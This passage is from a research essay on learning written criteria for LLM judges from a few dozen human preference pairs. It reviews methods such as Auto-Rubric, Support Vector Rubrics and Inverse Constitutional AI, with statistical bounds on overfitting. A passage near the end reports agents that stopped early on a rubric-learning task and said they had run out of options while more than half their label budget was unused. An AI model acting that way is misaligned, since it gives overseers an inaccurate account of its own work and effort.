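| Factual accuracy | 91.9 | 62.8 | 4.4 |
| Following the request | 85.9 | 59.2 | 3.7 |
| Clarity | 97.9 | 65.1 | 7.1 |
| Thoroughness | 97.2 | 65.9 | 4.8 |
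| Narrative and context | 71.9 | 68.2 | 3.7 |

Every heading improves the set, so none is fully redundant. But each is wrong on about a third or more of the pairs it covers, and "following the request" is wrong on two in five. Some errors will come from disagreements among the annotators, and others from pairs where a different quality mattered more.

One remedy is to also select criteria for how well they agree with the human choices. When Roy and colleagues did this with the criteria from their PReMISE method, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.6%.

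### How the finished list performs

The next table gives average scores over four test sets: RewardBench, RewardBench2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Qwen3-8B is the judge in the first five rows.

| Method | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| Unguided judge | 81.84 |
| Five example pairs in the prompt | 79.32 |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 84.45 |
| Auto-Rubric, from human labels | 84.60 |
| Auto-Rubric, from AI labels | 84.42 |
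| Trained reward model built on Qwen3-8B | 81.98 |
| Strongest trained reward model in the comparison | 90.93 |

Showing the judge five example pairs made it worse, especially on JudgeBench, where accuracy fell by more than five points, while giving it written criteria helped. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the criteria drew on 70 pairs, but it suggests that a judge can use a summary more easily than raw preference pairs.

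Inverse Constitutional AI groups similar candidate criteria, then keeps those that best match the recorded choices. Auto-Rubric instead selects for variety and scores 0.15 points higher. Replacing human labels with GPT-4's lowers the score by 0.18 points. These differences are small, so on these tests neither the selection rule nor the source of the labels matters much.

Auto-Rubric still leads the reward model built on Qwen3-8B by 2.6 points across the four tests, but it trails the strongest trained reward model by more than six points.

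More than half of Auto-Rubric's gain over the unguided judge comes from RewardBench2. On RewardBench, the gain is only 0.6 points. With the larger Qwen3-32B, scores on RewardBench2 rose by 25.5 points on questions with several acceptable answers, 10.3 on safety and 8.8 on factual accuracy, but only 0.6 on maths. The criteria lowered Qwen3-14B's score on RM-Bench from 87.7% to 83.2%, even though its average over the four tests rose.

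Qwen3-32B scored six to seven points higher on RewardBench2 with the criteria than without them, whether it voted once or thirty times on each item, so the judge's repeated voting in three of the test sets doesn't explain the improvement. The criteria also helped another company's model. GPT-4o scored 72.0% without criteria, 74.5% with criteria it had written itself and 79.0% with Qwen3-32B's.

Xie and colleagues also trained a model on labels from the guided judge. They compare it with some results from another paper, so differences in training could explain part of any gap. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* trained an image generator on its judge's verdicts, and the generator's score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures match their descriptions, rose from 0.66 to 0.80.

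The documentation for OpenJudge, a tool that includes Auto-Rubric, recommends 50 to 100 labelled examples. With fewer than 50, it suggests collecting more or having a model write criteria from a description of the task. It also advises leaving out pairs whose labels are debatable. That makes the criteria easier to learn, but close calls often show which of two good qualities matters more to people.

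### Keeping a thousand criteria and using six

Auto-Rubric gives the judge the same list for every request, so the prompt includes advice about narrative consistency even when the question is about arithmetic. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping a bank of 1,024 criteria and retrieving six for each request. It also learns a weight for each criterion.

To build the bank, a model reads a pair and writes between two and six criteria on which the chosen response does better. For each criterion i, the judge decides whether each response passes and which of the two is better. This gives a number zᵢ between −1.25 and 1.25, positive if the criterion favours response A. The overall verdict is

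F = Σ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ

where wᵢ is the criterion's general importance and αᵢ(x) is its relevance to request x. A small neural network calculates the relevance from the words of the request, and most criteria get exactly zero. If F is positive, A wins.

Take an invented case in which a user asks for a two-line email declining an invitation. Response A is two lines long. Response B is warmer and invites a reply, but runs to three paragraphs. Suppose "keeps to what the user asked for" has a combined weight of 0.6 and strongly favours A, while "has a friendly tone" and "encourages a reply" have weights of 0.1 each and strongly favour B. Then

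F = 0.6 × 1.25 − 0.1 × 1.25 − 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.5

and A wins. If each criterion had a weight of 1, F would be −1.25 and B would win by two votes to one.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise log(1 + e^(−F)) when A is the chosen response. This is the loss used to train an ordinary reward model, with F in place of the difference between two scores. Support Vector Rubrics is therefore a kind of reward model, but its inputs are verdicts a person can read. A further penalty discourages weighting similarly worded criteria at the same time.

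The name refers to support vector machines, older classifiers whose boundary between two categories depends on the cases nearest to it. After each of the first two rounds of training, Sun and colleagues collect the pairs the system gets wrong or barely gets right. A model writes plausible but inferior responses to make the comparisons harder, then proposes criteria for these difficult cases. The system removes near-duplicate criteria and any that carry little weight, rarely apply and help with few hard pairs.

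The main test is RubricBench, which has 1,147 pairs chosen because their superficial features tend to mislead judges. Each request comes with human-written criteria. GPT-OSS-120B is the judge throughout.

| Criteria given to the judge | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (unguided judge) | 55.2 |
| Written by the judge for each request | 59.0 |
| Written by people for each request | 83.1 |
| Support Vector Rubrics, complete | 82.8 |
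| Same, with equal weights | 64.3 |
| Same, without the penalty for similar criteria | 81.1 |
| Same, using only the top criterion | 81.5 |
| Bank built by asking what makes a good response | 73.5 |

Weighting the criteria equally lowers performance by 18.5 points, while removing the pressure for variety lowers it by only 1.7. A single well-chosen criterion does nearly as well as six. In this system, knowing which consideration should decide the case matters far more than having a varied list. The proposer also produces much better criteria when asked what separates two particular responses than when asked what makes a response good.

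This precision takes a lot of data. Sun and colleagues started from 36,591 pairs, more than 500 times the 70 that Auto-Rubric used. Seventy pairs could hardly support separate weights for 60 criteria, let alone a network that adjusts those weights for every request.

The gain also almost disappears on more ordinary comparisons. Across RewardBench, RewardBench2 and RM-Bench, accuracy averaged 87.2% with the criteria and 87.0% without them, compared with 90.3% for a trained reward model. Some individual categories changed much more. On RewardBench2, accuracy on following precise instructions rose from 67.5% to 81.9%, while accuracy on safety fell from 83.3% to 72.4%. Only 33 of the 1,024 criteria concern safety, which Sun and colleagues attribute to a shortage of relevant training pairs.

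The system probably also retrieves some irrelevant criteria. Sun and colleagues report that it selected its 33 safety criteria 14,603 times on RubricBench but its 159 coding criteria only 32 times, although the benchmark includes coding questions. These counts may be unreliable, because six criteria for each of 1,147 pairs would make only 6,882 selections in total. The system still got 83.4% of the coding pairs right, apparently with little help from its coding criteria.

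The learned and human-written criteria were similarly accurate, but they led to different choices on 27% of the pairs, and each set was right on about half of those. In one case, a user asked for help polishing a self-introduction for graduate school. One response offered four suggestions, and the other supplied the revised text. The learned criteria favoured the suggestions for their clear bullet points and coherence. One human-written criterion required the response to return a revised self-introduction, but the bank had no criterion for whether a response had done the task at all.

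## Do the pairs teach the judge anything it did not already believe?

Auto-Rubric's criteria scored almost the same whether people or GPT-4 had supplied the labels. This helps anyone short of annotators, but it raises doubt about what the human choices contribute. A capable judge has already learned a notion of quality from its training text and earlier human feedback. If a proposer reads thirty pairs and writes "prefers the answer that is accurate and well organised", accuracy may rise only because the judge now checks for qualities it was already trained to favour. In that case, the gain would not depend on who labelled the pairs.

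The obvious control is an unguided judge, which shows whether the pairs improve accuracy at all. A second control is a judge given criteria that a model wrote without seeing any human choices, since these might bring the same gain. The hardest test uses annotators whose preferences run against the judge's, because reminding a judge of its own standards won't help it predict the choices of people who reject them. Inverse Constitutional AI is unusual in having been tested in all three ways.

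### How Inverse Constitutional AI works

In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles and a language model judges responses by them. Findeis and colleagues instead derive principles from judgements, in five steps.

1. **Generate.** A language model reads one pair at a time, with the annotator's choice, and proposes rules of ten words or fewer that begin "Select the response that". It does this under two prompts. One asks for likely reasons. The other tells the model that the annotator was picking out bad texts, and asks for rules that favour a bad trait.
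2. **Cluster.** A standard algorithm, k-means, uses the rules' embeddings to sort them into groups with similar meanings.
3. **Pick one per cluster.** The choice is random.
4. **Test.** The judge reads every pair and records whether each rule favours A, B or neither.
5. **Filter.** Rules that do more harm than good go, and so do rules that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. The rest are ranked by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and the top few, usually five, form the criteria set.

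This ranking favors rules that cover more pairs. A rule that is right on 30 pairs and wrong on 12 scores 18, so it ranks above a rule that is right on all 15 pairs it covers.

The judge then receives the list with instructions to follow the rules where they apply and choose at random where they don't. Findeis and colleagues expect the judge to fill gaps in the list with its existing knowledge of human preferences, even though choosing at random should keep its own opinions out. Only their experiments on individuals and groups use a prompt that explicitly forbids the judge from using that knowledge.

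### Ordinary preferences

The main experiment uses AlpacaEval, which has 648 pairs, each judged by four people. Findeis and colleagues took the majority choice as the label, drew 65 pairs for learning and 65 for testing, and repeated this six times. They also ran everything with the labels reversed, so that the response most people rejected counted as the winner. GPT-4o wrote the criteria for both judges. The table gives average held-out accuracy in per cent.

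| Method | GPT-4o, real labels | GPT-4o, reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo, real labels | GPT-3.5-Turbo, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided judge | 72.6 | 26.9 | 64.9 | 35.9 |
| Unguided judge, verdicts flipped | 28.0 | 72.3 | 33.1 | 66.7 |
| Criteria written without labels | 69.1 | 30.2 | 67.2 | 33.9 |
| Learned criteria | 68.5 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 39.5 |

The third row shows an adaptation of PopAlign, an earlier method. For each pair, the judge writes down what makes a response good or bad, then chooses between the two responses.

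With the real labels, GPT-4o did about four points worse with learned criteria than with none, a difference of fewer than three pairs in 65. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 2.6 points from the learned criteria, but it gained 2.3 from criteria derived without any input from the annotators. These two columns show no sign that the labels taught either judge anything. Findeis and colleagues wanted to match the unguided judge with a list that people could read, and they roughly did. They hadn't expected an improvement here.

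In a much larger test, a judge improved without labels. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges against 10,200 human choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4o matched 67.1% of the choices on its own, but only 55.2% with criteria it had written from the request alone. Refining the criteria, without using any human choices, raised accuracy to 73.7%. The method shows the model that writes the criteria eight sample responses and splits any criterion that more than two of them satisfy. It drops near-duplicates, along with any criterion that favours a response from Llama 3 8B, a small model, over one from GPT-4o. Finally, it gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts are correlated.

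So GPT-4o improved by 6.6 points on human preferences without seeing any of them. With 70 labelled pairs, Auto-Rubric improved a different judge by 6.5 points on a different test. The assumption that GPT-4o writes better responses than Llama 3 8B is a kind of label, but it contains no information about any particular annotator. An improvement of six or seven points over an unguided judge is therefore poor evidence that the judge has learned what these annotators want.

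### Criteria that no person had a hand in

*Rubrics on Trial* builds a new list of criteria for each request. The list starts empty, and for up to ten rounds a proposer adds one criterion or splits an existing one. Each change must pass the two tests from the prime-number example, in which a language model compares a response that meets the new criterion with one that breaks it. A model's preferences therefore decide every step, and if the finished criteria predict what people choose, it is because people and the model already agreed.

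The resulting criteria averaged 79.24% over nine evaluation sets from JudgeBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench. Criteria written in a single attempt averaged 71.07%, and the best competing method averaged 76.01%. None of the baselines is a judge without criteria, so the gain from having criteria at all is unknown.

Much of the 79.24% also has little to do with taste. JudgeBench's labels record which response is objectively correct, and the proposer is instructed to include the expected fact or result in the criterion. For the prime-number question, the first criterion is that the response selects 29. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the criteria and GPT-4.1-mini applied them, so in many cases DeepSeek-V4-Flash may have solved the problem and passed the answer to GPT-4.1-mini.

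The results fit this explanation fairly well. Accuracy was 27.5 points higher than with single-attempt criteria on JudgeBench's reasoning questions, but only 5.0 points higher on RM-Bench's chat questions and 3.7 on RewardBench's hard chat questions. Accuracy on JudgeBench also depended heavily on which model wrote the criteria, ranging from 64.0% with GPT-4.1 to 86.2% with GLM-5.1. On the hard chat questions, RubricARM, a proposer trained to predict preferences, did slightly better than *Rubrics on Trial*, although it was more than 11 points behind on average.

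When criteria written without preference labels do as well as learned ones, the test score mostly reflects ideas of quality that the judge already shares with the annotators. The pairs may still have taught the judge something that the score can't show, since two lists of criteria can get the same score by being right about different pairs.

A model can't work out by itself what people meant by an ambiguous criterion. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five judges from three companies rate news summaries, found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, and asked one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, to clarify them. Agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change, and if anything it was slightly higher when the model rewrote clauses that the judges had disagreed about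 less. Han and Kim attribute this to the editing model picking one of several possible readings without information about which one the annotators had in mind. They suggest using the judges' disagreements to find the unclear clauses and a small set of human labels to decide what those clauses should say. Preference pairs may be better suited to this narrower task than to discovering the whole standard.

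### Arbitrary and reversed preferences

Findeis and colleagues tested whether pairs can teach a judge something it has no view on by inventing annotators with three arbitrary tastes: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. They generated ten pairs for each taste. GPT-3.5-Turbo matched 37.8% of the choices unguided, 38.9% with label-free criteria, and 86.7% with five learned criteria. With a single learned criterion it matched only 52.2%, as expected with three separate tastes to convey.

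A judge using the best list of criteria got 97% of the pairs right, though this figure may be a little high because the criteria were tested on the same 30 pairs they were learned from. Two criteria in that list favour blue, and the judge could hardly have scored so well if a third of the pairs had favoured green. The paper's description therefore probably has the colours the wrong way round. If so, the method recovered the preference in the labels even though the paper described it incorrectly.

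The reversed AlpacaEval labels test this on held-out pairs. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.9% unguided to 66.4% with learned criteria, but only to 30.2% with label-free criteria. Only the labels can explain this difference. Most of their influence came through testing and filtering. When Findeis and colleagues replaced those steps with a random draw from the candidates, accuracy dropped to 40.8%. These steps matter because the two generation prompts produce opposing rules, and the method has to choose between them.

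The advantage remained with 324 pairs for learning and 324 for testing, where GPT-4o rose from 33.8% to 61.5%. One list that GPT-4o wrote also raised Claude 3 Opus from 24.2% to 58.9%. GPT-3.5-Turbo hardly changed, so some judges keep applying their own criteria even when given others. A small reward model trained on the same 65 pairs did no better, at 38.5%.

The pairs may have taught GPT-4o only that the annotators' labels tend to be the opposite of its own verdicts. Flipping the unguided judge's verdicts gives 72.3% agreement, six points better than the learned criteria, and it takes very few pairs to learn that they should be flipped. If a judge agrees with the annotators on either 73% or 27% of all pairs, checking whether it agrees on most of nine labelled pairs correctly identifies which about 93% of the time.

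The learned criteria seem to amount to an instruction to choose the worse response. They ask for responses that contain "incorrect or nonsensical logic", lack depth or end abruptly. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few such criteria push the model into an "opposite persona", which then chooses the worse response even in cases that no criterion covers. If so, the judge is still relying almost entirely on its old notion of quality, but in reverse. The results on cats and lemon ice cream are better evidence that criteria can carry specific information, because there the judge had no relevant standard to invert, and flipping its verdicts gave only 62.2%.

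Real annotators can also want opposite things. Anthropic has published one set of comparisons in which people chose the more helpful response and another in which they chose the less harmful one, often to requests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Findeis and colleagues learned criteria from 100 pairs of each kind and tested them on 1,000 others. With either list of criteria, the judge did better than the unguided judge on the kind of data the list came from, but badly on the other kind. This is the clearest case in which a judge learned something from real people's labels that held up on new pairs. However, it largely learned which instruction the annotators had been given, which Anthropic could have told it in a sentence.

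### Individuals and groups

Most people who want to learn criteria from a few dozen pairs have annotators whose standards for a good answer broadly match the judge's but differ in particular ways.

Findeis and colleagues used two large collections of preference pairs to test a criterion that favours neutrality over providing information. On the pairs it covered, the criterion matched 58.0% of choices in PRISM, where people from many countries discuss values and controversial subjects with chatbots, and 40.8% in Chatbot Arena. The judge and the criterion's wording were the same, so the difference must come from the labels or the topics.

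Their attempt to capture individuals is much less convincing. They chose two Chatbot Arena users with different preferences, one with 12 pairs and one with 9, and learned three criteria for each. The first user's criteria raised accuracy from 83.3% to 93.1%, and the second user's from 88.9% to 94.4%. Averaged over six runs, that is a little over one more pair judged correctly for the first user and half a pair for the second. They held out no pairs. One of the first user's criteria requires an accurate timeline of the Beatles, and another requires context about the word "plagiarism". These criteria probably fit only the conversations they came from.

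Findeis and colleagues based their tests of group preferences on two findings about PRISM: people born in one region liked the model Mistral-7b more than others did, and people born in another disliked Llama-2-7b. They took 30 pairs in which the first group had chosen Mistral and 80 in which the second had rejected Llama. They again tested on the same pairs they had learned from.

| Criteria given to GPT-4o | First group's choices (%) | Second group's choices (%) |
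|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Learned from the first group | 77.2 | 37.9 |
| Learned from the second group | 50.0 | 61.5 |

The first group's criteria repeatedly include conciseness, but this doesn't show that the group values brevity. Mistral wins all 30 pairs because they were selected that way, so a criterion that describes Mistral's style would score well on them whoever the annotators were. To learn something about the group, one would have to include the pairs in which its members rejected Mistral, or run the same procedure on Mistral's wins among everyone else.

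Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) ran the missing held-out test on 89 Chatbot Arena users and 378 PRISM users in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. Each user had at least five pairs, and the typical user had 7 in Chatbot Arena and 22 in PRISM. The researchers kept only pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed, so a shared notion of quality wouldn't settle them. Their method has a model predict which response the user chose and explain why, keeps the explanations that led to correct predictions, and turns them into a written profile of the user. It also selects a few of the user's earlier pairs to show the judge as examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two sizes of Llama model.

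| Given to the judge | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.7 | 56.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Written profile | 57.4 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Example pairs | 55.1 | 62.0 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| Both | 57.9 | 62.0 | 53.3 | 57.0 |

The margin of error is about four points for Arena and just over one for PRISM. With the larger model, the user's own pairs clearly helped on PRISM and probably did on Arena, so they contained information the judge lacked, but the written profile did not convey it. Profiles helped the smaller model more, especially when it wrote them using instructions refined with the larger one. With those profiles, it reached 59.2% on Arena.

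Auto-Rubric reports the opposite result, with written criteria improving the judge and raw example pairs making it worse. The models and prompts differ, but the contrast has a plausible explanation. On standard test sets, a summary such as "be accurate and clear" covers most of what matters. One person's particular preferences are harder to put into a general statement, and examples may preserve details that the summary loses. However, *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) reports that a judge with a user's raw history in its prompt did reasonably well on Amazon reviews but was inconsistent on other kinds of writing.

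What the judge still has to learn may be common to many users rather than specific to one. Ryan and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model on comparisons from many users, with no personal information. With the 70B model, it reached 71.5% on Arena and 63.5% on PRISM, well above any result with profiles or examples. Much of what the unguided judge was missing must therefore be common to these users, and learning it took thousands of pairs. Newer judges may have learned some of it before the experiment. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.1% on Arena unguided and 66.4% with profiles and examples, and Ryan and colleagues suspect that its developers had trained it on the public Arena data.

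The profiles are fairly generic. PRISM's users had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each profile was a strong match for such a statement. Profiles from the 70B model matched their own user's statement 56.1% of the time and a randomly chosen user's statement about 46% of the time.

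## How much can a few dozen pairs establish?

The typical Chatbot Arena user in Ryan and colleagues' experiment had seven preference pairs, and Findeis and colleagues learned their main criteria from 65. Chance has a large effect on results from samples this small, whatever the judge believed beforehand, but most of that effect can be calculated.

### One criterion, thirty pairs

Suppose a criterion applies to all 30 of an annotator's pairs and favours the chosen response on 21 of them, an accuracy of 70%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true accuracies that fit this result, runs from 52% to 83%. The criterion may therefore predict this person's choices very well or barely better than chance.

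A researcher could keep only criteria that are right on at least 20 of the 30 pairs. A worthless criterion that is right half the time would pass this test about 5% of the time. But a criterion with a true accuracy of 65% gets 19.5 pairs right on average, so it would fail about half the time. Such a criterion is worth keeping, because 65% is respectable in this field. Auto-Rubric's five headings scored between 59% and 68% on the pairs they covered. To accept a 65% criterion four times in five while still passing only 5% of worthless ones, the researcher would need about 70 pairs.

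The uncertainty is greater when a criterion applies to few of the pairs. If it favours one of the responses on only 20% of pairs, 30 pairs test it just six times. Even if it is right all six times, the interval for its accuracy runs from 61% to 100%, and a criterion that guesses at random would do as well one time in 64. Testing it 70 times would take 350 pairs. Inverse Constitutional AI discards rules that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs, but with 65 pairs, a rule that applies to only seven can pass this filter.

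### The best of a hundred

Researchers rarely test just one criterion. If a proposer writes 100 worthless candidates, about five will get 20 or more of the 30 pairs right. If their errors are independent, the best one will get at least 22 right, or 73%, more often than not. Anyone who saw only that criterion and its score would think it was good.

The damage depends on how many sound candidates there are alongside the worthless ones. The next table assumes 100 candidates, each either worthless or 65% accurate, and the same bar of 20 out of 30.

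| Sound candidates among the 100 | Sound ones that pass | Worthless ones that pass | Worthless share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 20 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 28% |
| 50 | 25.4 | 2.5 | 9% |

Every row uses the same pairs and the same threshold for accepting a criterion, so how trustworthy the resulting list is depends on how good the proposer's ideas are.

In practice, the candidate criteria overlap. A hundred criteria that restate fifteen ideas give fewer independent chances for a worthless one to pass by luck than a hundred unrelated criteria would. But when a worthless criterion does pass by luck, its paraphrases pass too, so five similar criteria passing together is hardly better evidence than one.

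### How large can the gap be?

A standard bound limits how far selection can mislead. For a single criterion chosen in advance and tested on n independent pairs, Hoeffding's inequality states that the chance of its observed accuracy exceeding its true accuracy by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). With k criteria, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most the sum of the separate chances, k·e^(−2nε²). Set that equal to δ, the risk one is willing to take, and solve for ε:

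gap ≤ √( ln(k/δ) / 2n )

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all k criteria at once, including whichever one looks best. For 100 candidate criteria, a gap of 0.1 and 95% confidence, n must be ln(100/0.05) / (2 × 0.1²) = 7.6/0.02, or about 380 pairs.

| Candidates | Pairs needed for a gap of 0.1 | Gap with 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 380 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 610 | 0.45 |
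| Every set of five drawn from 100 (75 million) | 1,060 | 0.59 |
| Every string of ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 4,750 | 1.26 |

The number of pairs needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, but halving the gap from 0.1 to 0.05 quadruples the number of pairs.

With 30 pairs and 100 candidates, a winner that scores 80% is guaranteed a true accuracy of only 44%, which is worse than chance. This bound isn't far off, although bounds like it have a reputation for pessimism. Among 100 independent candidates that are no better than chance, the best gets 24 or more of the 30 pairs right about 7% of the time, a gap of at least 0.3 between its measured and true accuracy.

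The fourth row matters because these methods return lists of criteria. If the proposer writes 100 criteria and a method searches for the five that together best reproduce the choices, it is choosing among 75 million combinations.

### Criteria written after reading the pairs

The derivation assumes that someone fixed the k candidates before seeing the pairs, but most methods in this field break that assumption. A criterion written to explain pair 7, like Auto-Rubric's tip about Sumerian texts, will almost certainly be right about pair 7, so pair 7 can't be used to test it.

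Having the proposer return only one criterion doesn't help either. k must still count every criterion it might have written, because with other pairs it would have written something else. Inverse Constitutional AI limits its rules to ten words, which allows 10⁴⁰ possible strings even with a vocabulary of only 10,000 words. With 30 pairs, the gap is then above 1 (last row of the table). Accuracy can't be off by more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out.

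Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, of course, and no proposer would write them. One can use this fact. The derivation divided the risk δ equally among the candidates, but the shares needn't be equal. Suppose that before anyone looks at the pairs, a language model gives each possible criterion c a probability P(c), and that c's share of the risk is P(c)·δ. The shares still add up to no more than δ, and the gap for criterion c becomes

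√( (ln(1/P(c)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The penalty on a phrase is larger the less probable the model considers it. The proposer can now read the pairs before it writes, as long as the probabilities were fixed before it read them.

In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used a close relative of this formula to explain why prompts overfit so little, though for image recognition rather than preferences. Their program built a short description of each category, one word piece at a time, always adding the piece that most improved accuracy on the training images. With 20 images in each of ten categories, the descriptions were wrong on 2% of the training images and 13.8% of new ones. The bound that treats all strings alike put the true error below 167.5%, which is useless. Using a language model's probabilities lowered the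 bound to 63.4%. That is still far above 13.8%, but it does establish that the descriptions do better than guessing among the ten categories, which would be wrong 90% of the time.

The same experiment shows that a classifier can perform well without a useful guarantee. A conventional classifier trained on the same 200 images had an error of 3.8% on new ones, much lower than that of the descriptions, but the bound on its error was 259%.

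Akinwande and colleagues also gave some of the training images random labels. Accuracy on the training images and on new images fell together, which suggests that a short text can't memorise much noise. That is more reassuring about ten-word rules than about criteria like CritiQ's, one of which grew to several paragraphs of conditions and exceptions.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried the idea with 150 to 300 examples. Their task was to write a question that makes Gemini 2.0 Flash recognise hate speech. When they optimised for accuracy alone, they got a long question that listed race, religion, ethnicity and other characteristics, with an error of 8.7% in training and 14.1% on test data. When they optimised the bound, using a model given only the task's topic, they got "Is this hate speech?", with an error of 13.1% in training and 11.2% on test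 data. The confidence intervals for the test errors overlap, so the improvement may be luck. The bound itself was 46.8%. With a model given no information about the task, the best bound was 88.2%.

These results don't make 30 pairs enough. The model gave "Is this hate speech?" a probability of about one in 36 million, and by the formula above, even a criterion as natural as this one would need about 1,000 pairs for a gap of 0.1. When a few dozen pairs do produce a good list, it is because most of the criteria the proposer wrote were already sound, as in the bottom row of the first table. Sun and colleagues similarly expect the criteria that separate good responses from bad ones to come from a small, recurring vocabulary, such as factuality, completeness and safety. This assumption is reasonable, but 30 pairs are too few to check it.

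Counting bits also shows how much the model contributes. If an annotator follows a standard 75% of the time and departs from it at random otherwise, each choice conveys at most 0.19 bits about that standard. Thirty choices then convey at most 5.7 bits, enough to pick one standard out of about 50. At 90%, thirty choices can pick one out of about 60,000. Any further detail in the finished criteria must have come from the proposer or from chance features of the sample.

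A proposer guided by plausibility works less well for people with unusual preferences. It will readily accept a conventional criterion that happens to fit, but will need much more evidence for one that people seldom hold. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Their bounds depend on the underlying model already being able to do the task when given the right short text, and their analysis can't explain that ability.

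### Learning a rubric that someone has hidden

Nobody knows human annotators' true criteria, so the learned criteria can't be checked against them. *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by hiding a known rubric inside a language-model judge. The team works at Fulcrum, a company that studies AI agents on long tasks, and is interested in how agents use a limited resource.

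The task is to learn what a judge of poetry likes. Each of five judges has a secret rubric based on the style of a particular poet, such as Milton, and awards partial credit for each feature it finds. An agent writes instructions for poems, a small model (Haiku 4.5) follows them, and the judge (Opus 4.6) returns a score for each poem. Every score uses up one label from the agent's budget. When the agent is ready, it submits its final instructions, which the researchers test on new topics. They report the result as

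(score − score with no guidance) / (score with the rubric visible − score with no guidance)

so 0 means that the agent learned nothing useful and 1 means that it did as well as instructions written with the rubric in view. A score above 1 is possible.

Four models acted as the agent, with three runs against each judge. Average scores rose with the label budget. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best when labels were scarce, but it gained nothing from the largest budget, 10,000 labels, and its score levelled off near that of the older Opus 4.6.

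One Fable 5 run against the Milton judge, the hardest of the five, could use up to 1,000 labels. The agent spent its first 42 comparing styles. A generic "skilled poet" prompt averaged 3.3, free verse 3.0 and high Romantic verse 4.1. It then looked for features that high-scoring poems shared, added the promising ones, and removed some to see whether the score fell. After about 210 labels, a batch averaged 6.5, and later batches hardly improved on that. The agent stopped after 478 labels, having closed 91% of the gap. In this run, a few dozen labels gave the agent a rough idea of the right style, but it needed a few hundred to get most of the rubric's value.

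The run also shows a selection effect, since the highest of 36 noisy averages usually overstates quality a little. The agent's best batch of 15 poems averaged 6.67, while its final instructions averaged 6.19 on new topics.

Fulcrum's *Agents are under-elicited*, a follow-up from the same month, suggests that the agents stopped improving before they had learned all they could from the labels. With a budget of 10,000 labels, Opus 4.6 stopped after about 2,600 on average and scored 0.47. The researchers then told it that near-perfect scores were possible, gave it some advice on searching, and handed the work to a fresh copy of the agent each time it tried to finish. It used about 9,800 labels and scored 0.85. These changes also roughly doubled the score at smaller budgets, although 100 labels was the lowest budget at which the agents still showed traces of learning. GPT-5.5, with a budget of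 1,000, improved from 0.13 to 0.41 when the researchers added a single remark that the task was learnable. When the researchers simply told agents to keep working, most said they had run out of options, typically with more than half their labels unused.

So an agent's belief that it has found the best criteria is poor evidence that it has. The remedy doesn't carry over well to people. The researchers could promise the agent a score of around 9 because they had written the rubrics, but nobody can promise that for a human annotator, whose choices may have a low agreement ceiling or follow no settled standard.

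Learning from people is harder in other ways too. A score with partial credit carries more information than a choice between two responses. The agent could also design its own experiments, changing one feature of the poems at a time, whereas a proposer usually gets a fixed set of pairs that differ in many ways at once. The judge was also a language model, in some runs the same model as the agent, so the two probably had similar criteria for what makes a poem Miltonic. Fulcrum's task is harder in one respect, because the agent has to get a weak model to write the poems as well as work out what the judge rewards. Since the score measures those poems, a high score doesn't show that the agent could write down the rubric.

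### Spending the pairs well

The simplest protection is to use separate pairs for writing the criteria, selecting among them, and testing the final list. Because the candidates are fixed before selection begins, the bound applies to the selection pairs. The test pairs then give an unbiased estimate of the final list's accuracy. Without them, a large drop in accuracy on new pairs can go unnoticed. In one experiment that combined criteria by majority vote, accuracy fell from 69.5% on the training pairs to 60.7% on new ones.

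With 30 pairs, though, three equal parts leave only ten for the test, and a score of 7 out of 10 has an interval from 40% to 89%. Cross-validation makes better use of the pairs. Each of five rounds uses 24 pairs to write and select criteria and the other six to test them, so that every pair is used for testing once. The average score describes the procedure more than any one list of criteria, since the five lists will differ. A criterion that appears in all five lists is less likely to reflect chance features of a few pairs, although it may also recur because the proposer writes it regardless of which pairs it is given.

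Comparing the learned criteria with an unguided judge takes more data than people tend to expect, because only the pairs on which the two disagree are informative. If they disagree on 12 of 60 test pairs and the learned criteria are right on eight of those, the learned criteria gain almost seven percentage points in accuracy. But if each were equally likely to be right when they disagree, the learned criteria would still be right on eight or more of the 12 pairs 19% of the time.

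Choosing which pairs to show people can help a great deal. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) describe each answer by a set of numerical features and assume that people prefer answers with a higher weighted sum of them. Before collecting any responses, their method calculates how often to ask each question so that people's responses will give good estimates of all the weights. It maximises the logarithm of a determinant, much as Auto-Rubric does when it picks varied criteria. Variety is a safer goal here than in Auto-Rubric, because a person still answers every question.

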